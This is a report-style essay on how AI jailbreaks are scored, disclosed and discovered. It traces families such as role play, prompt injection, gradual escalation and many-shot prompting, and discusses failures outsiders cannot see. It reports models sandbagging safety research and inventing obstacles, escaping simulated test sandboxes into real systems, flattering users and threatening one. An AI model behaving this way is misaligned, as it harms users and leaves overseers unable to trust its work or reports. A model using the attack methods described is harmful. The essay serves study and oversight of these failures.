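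With the scale, both sides could therefore have argued about whether Fable 5 had done anything that other models couldn't, which is a narrower and better question than whether to call what happened a jailbreak. The scale would not have addressed the officials' more reasonable worry, because the capability score depends on what a jailbreak has been shown to produce, and Amazon had tried only fairly simple code.

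### What scores well, and who was asked

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

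This makes sense as a measure of how much one model adds to an attacker's options. But it also lets a jailbreak be rated less severe without anyone fixing it, because competitors' models now help with the same attack. If every company's model does, each company can rate its own jailbreak at zero. The CERT Coordination Center took the opposite view of the jailbreak that Dave Kuszmar found in eight chatbots. It considered the jailbreak more worrying because so many products shared it.

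The scale also doesn't reward the skill that independent testers are proudest of. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores low on discoverability, and one that needs expert prompting every time scores low on ease. A clumsy trick that anybody can copy scores higher on both. That makes sense for deciding what to fix most urgently, but it would be a poor basis for prizes. Posting a technique publicly also raises its score, so paying by severity would reward finders for making the problem worse. Anthropic's draft proposes using the scale to decide how fast to respond, and doesn't mention pay.

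To score well on capability gain, a finder has to show that the model's output would help an expert attacker. Many amateurs can't judge that, and they would also have to run the same task on other models for comparison. Amazon can easily do both. The scale includes only computer attacks and excludes scams that don't involve malware, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that get a chatbot to produce fraud or prejudice.

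Anthropic wrote the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with organisations that defend important software, and received feedback from the government. None of the partners it named is an independent tester. Amazon's position is especially odd because it found the disputed jailbreak, owns part of the company that had to assess it, and is now helping to write the rules for future cases.

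Outsiders could comment once the draft was public. Anthropic invited criticism from academia and civil society as well as industry, and the industry's proposed scale is still open for comment. This gives outsiders a real chance to influence the scale, but adjusting how its four axes are scored is easier than persuading a group of large companies to choose different axes.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This would have made reporting much easier for Kuszmar, who spent weeks in 2024 looking for someone at OpenAI to tell. But Anthropic reviews the reports itself, and a finder who thinks it has rated a jailbreak too low has no independent body to appeal to.

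Other developers offer finders less, and a shared scale doesn't help when the developer won't read the report. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, researchers at Adversa AI reported a new technique to xAI on 3 June and followed up twice in August without a reply. They couldn't report it to Google because its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

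### The technique Pliny kept to himself

On 24 July Pliny announced that he had a universal technique and would not publish it. No developer appears to have confirmed the technique in public, and Pliny doesn't appear to have released it since. Anthropic's contractors found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in the tests that Anthropic published in September, but that is weak evidence against his claim, because they may never have tried his method.

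A claim like this is almost impossible to grade because nobody can score the jailbreak's capability gain or breadth without seeing what the model produced. Anthropic's draft gives a technique zero for discoverability if a "trusted reporter" keeps it confidential, and it isn't clear whether a pseudonymous critic of the company would qualify. Publishing the technique would settle the argument but also let anyone use it. Pliny could instead demonstrate it to someone both sides trust, such as the UK AI Security Institute, though he doesn't much like private arrangements.

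If he tested the technique on Fable 5, Anthropic may have had a copy of it anyway. The company keeps customers' data from the model for 30 days, partly to study unreported jailbreaks.

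## Which failures did outsiders find first, and which can they not find?

Pliny's unpublished technique may be something nobody has seen before, or it may be an old method reworded. People call many jailbreaks "novel", in at least three senses. The jailbreak may use a type of technique that nobody had described before, it may be a known technique that works on a new model, or it may be an independent rediscovery, which is new only to the finder.

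Many of the headlines are about known techniques used on new models, and the rewording that Amazon's researchers tried on Fable 5 is arguably an example. These findings are still worth reporting, because techniques that seem to have stopped working often still work. In the winter of 2022, someone told Inie and colleagues that the classic form of prompt injection no longer seemed to work on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether it had lasted only "from early 2022 to late 2022". In the Gray Swan contest published in March 2026, prompt injection worked at least some of the time on all 13 models.

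How often people find a new family of jailbreaks depends on how finely you divide the families. Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreak prompts by wording and got 131 families, while Inie and colleagues grouped methods by approach and got 12 strategies. Someone could keep posting prompts with new wording that all use one of those 12 strategies.

Another team, led by Liu, sorted 78 prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website into ten patterns, which Inie and colleagues found comparable to the categories they had drawn from interviews. Because the two teams used different kinds of evidence, the agreement suggests that hobbyists were already using most of the broad approaches by early 2023. But both teams studied much the same online crowd, so they could have missed the same things.

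### Finding what somebody else has found

In 2024 a student on an AI safety course was playing with Meta's free chatbot on WhatsApp. He had seen elaborate jailbreaks online but didn't want to put in the effort, so he tried gradual escalation in plain English. This got the chatbot to swear and write sexual material. The method also worked on Mixtral and two versions of ChatGPT, but failed on Gemini and two Claude models.

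His method was a variant of gradual escalation, which he later learned Meta's own researchers had described that summer in their paper on the Llama 3 models. Microsoft's researchers had published their version in April, and someone Inie and colleagues interviewed had been doing much the same in the winter of 2022.

Experienced people rediscover techniques too. In May 2025 Willison learned from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 that his favourite jailbreaking technique, which makes the model appear to have already begun a harmful answer, had a name.

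Rediscovery is common partly because jailbreakers have no shared vocabulary, which makes it hard to look up a technique that other people may call something else. The people in the interview study used at least 25 different terms for the activity as a whole, and much of what they knew existed only in screenshots online.

A developer may learn from the rediscovery of a years-old technique. If a student avoiding hard work finds it by accident, many other people can too. Meta's researchers had already written about the weakness, but their company's chatbot still had it.

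### Who found the main families

The best-documented dispute over who found a failure first concerns prompt injection. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 abandoning its instructions when a user's text told it to. Willison, an independent programmer, named the problem on 12 September. Within days, Twitter users were making a company's automated account say ridiculous things.

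But Preamble, a small AI security company, had found prompt injection before Goodside. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI about the flaw on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Wikipedia credits the discovery to Preamble's Jonathan Cefalu, who called it "command injection". Preamble kept the report private until 22 September, although its researchers had posted a paper on hand-written attacks at the start of that month, about a week before Goodside's examples.

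Preamble sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from being first. It claims the discovery in a later account, *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, and credits Willison with the name. But it has published images of its emails, and nobody seems to have produced an earlier report. Preamble followed the usual practice of telling the developer first, and for four months hardly anyone outside the two companies could learn from its finding. Goodside and Willison posted at once and got most of the credit.

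In August 2022, Anthropic's researchers published a paper describing "roleplay attacks", which ask a model to answer as a character who has no rules. They had come across the idea while informally testing their own model, and it was missing from the roughly 39,000 attacks they had collected from paid crowdworkers. ChatGPT's users, who usually get the credit for these jailbreaks, were sharing them within weeks of its launch that November. Most of these users had probably never heard of the paper and rediscovered the idea independently.

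The table gives the earliest known public account of each main family, along with any sign that people were using it before then.

| Family | Earliest known public account | Finder's position | Earlier or informal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | August 2022 | Researchers at Anthropic | None known; ChatGPT users spread it from December 2022 |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | A security company (Preamble), then a data scientist (Goodside) | Preamble's private report, May 2022 |
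| Text disguised with simple codes | July 2023, in a paper by Wei and colleagues | Academics | Jailbreakers in the interview study, winter 2022–23 |
| Machine-generated suffixes | July 2023 | Academics, including Matt Fredrikson | Similar strings against the older GPT-2, 2019, also by academics |
| Gradual escalation | February 2024, then April 2024 | Academics, then researchers at Microsoft | A jailbreaker in the interview study, winter 2022–23 |
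| Very long prompts full of examples | April 2024 | Researchers at Anthropic | Short versions in the interview study, winter 2022–23 |

Gradual escalation is the clearest case of informal use coming first. The interviewee who used it wanted a model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips, a well-known thought experiment about AI. He succeeded by asking for slightly more each time. Inie and colleagues note that researchers later described this as the foot-in-the-door technique, a term from psychology. That was more than a year after the interviews. Walls credits Microsoft's researchers, who wrote up the method after it was already in use. They also tested it systematically and built software to automate it.

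Nobody was going to produce Fredrikson's machine-generated suffixes, which are strings of near-gibberish, by typing. But about six months before the paper, one interviewee predicted something like them, saying that people would give up on English and use precise instructions that "confuse the model in unforeseeable ways". In June 2026 Willison was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever fully dealt with this kind of attack.

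The last row is a mixed case. Another interviewee, talking about steering models in general, said that giving a model a few examples fixed most problems. Anthropic's researchers showed that hundreds of examples in one prompt could overwhelm safety training. The first ChatGPT couldn't accept a prompt that long, so hobbyists in 2022 could hardly have found the full version of the attack.

Some failures that outsiders seem to have found first only loosely match what researchers later reported. In November 2025, researchers in Italy reported that harmful requests written in verse got past the safeguards of many models. Almost three years earlier, one of the interviewees had used a poem to get instructions for raising the dead. But he had asked the model to write the poem, whereas the researchers put their requests into verse, and a model could easily be vulnerable to one method and not the other.

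For several families of jailbreak, people outside the companies were using the idea at least six months before anyone published a paper on it. It is much harder to find a family that an amateur described first, so the popular claim that amateurs discover novel jailbreaks is only partly right. Goodside comes closest, but he worked with data for a living. Some of the interviewees were also professionals, and one of them described a team that had started with academic methods, then gone back to "what literally every Twitter user has been doing".

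The evidence is also skewed towards the hobbyists. We know what they were trying in the winter of 2022 because researchers interviewed them then, but nobody has published equivalent interviews with OpenAI or Anthropic staff from the same months. The role-play case shows that a company could know about a technique before the public did.

### Failures that nobody had to hunt for

Ordinary users have also found failures without attacking anything. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of people. Within days it was insulting some of them and arguing about what year it was. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published its hidden instructions, that he was a threat. In a two-hour conversation it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

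This persona became known as Sydney, after a codename in the chatbot's system prompt. Roose had deliberately asked about its darker wishes, so his conversation was somewhere between ordinary use and an attack. Others had only wanted to know when a film was showing. Microsoft blamed long conversations and limited each one to five turns. The previous November, about ten weeks before the launch, a user had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney".

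Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI's hired experts had been testing since August. Those experts may never have tested Sydney, because Microsoft had adapted the model for its own product. They had also been looking mainly for dangerous or biased answers in their own fields. The public discovered how the chatbot behaved in long conversations.

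ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was a different sort of failure, because each answer could look fine by itself. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it, including terrible business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Users noticed that flattery, which researchers had been measuring in language models since 2022, had suddenly become much worse in a product with around 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's own account, published on 2 May, some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

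Users in the trial helped get the update released, and it took a much larger number of users, comparing screenshots, to recognise the problem. People are poor at noticing flattery directed at themselves, so an individual tester chatting with the model might have come away pleased.

### What a chat window cannot show

Outsiders can only test models they are allowed to use. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 includes transcripts of an earlier, unreleased version trying to help a user find nuclear material on a simulated black market. Anthropic reduced this behaviour before release, so customers had no chance to report it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal system known only as Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Members of the public couldn't have jailbroken it because they had no way to send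 it a message.

Safeguards can hide a model's behaviour from users even after release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards meant to prevent Fable 5's use in computer attacks. It gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Fable 5's classifiers would probably have stopped a user who set the same task.

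Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during Anthropic's own tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Even the company found these cases hard to spot. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, reported three incidents in July, and then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts. In August, it found a fourth incident in that set while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. An outsider couldn't have run these searches, although METR's involvement helped uncover the fourth incident.

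Few people have the knowledge to recognise certain failures, even when they see them. A hobbyist who gets a chatbot to answer a question about nuclear weapons usually can't tell whether the answer is correct, and neither can most of the developer's staff. According to the Opus 4 card, Anthropic leaves nuclear testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. To protect secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only general results and guidance, which the company doesn't publish.

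The specialist could also come from outside physics. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports on advice that Anthropic gave other developers in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but Anthropic considers it a failure to turn away someone in a crisis. A jailbreaker looking for forbidden answers might not think to report a refusal, but a crisis counsellor would notice it at once, using only an ordinary account.

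### Misalignment inside the company

Outsiders have the most trouble finding failures that occur when a developer uses its own models. Companies now have AI agents write code, run experiments and help with safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could do damage in this work without talking to a customer. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that misalignment was more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

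OpenAI has reported a mild example. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless steps to safety research tasks, dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capability versions, according to the OpenAI post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's misalignment monitors hadn't flagged the problem.

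Marcus Williams, who commented on the findings, saw no evidence that the model was underperforming as a strategy. He thought it might be treating the tasks as suspicious but avoiding an open refusal. Someone using Astra for one safety task would have seen only poor work. An outsider with programming skills could have run the same comparison on the released model, but would first have needed to suspect a difference.

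METR has come closest to checking from outside. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They used the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right about why the risk was low, it could rise as the models improve.

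Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider could carefully read all 186 pages of the public report and still have too favourable a view of the monitoring.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the public version, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons for eleven months. A jailbreaker might have found that gap, depending on where it was, but could not have found the monitoring problems.

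METR's reviewers read a document that Anthropic had written and didn't test the models for their review, which they described as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but didn't change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

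More access doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI left most of the important evidence in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside the four companies. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had a high level of access for this study, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also listed what it had and hadn't been able to discuss, but some of the missing evidence was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.
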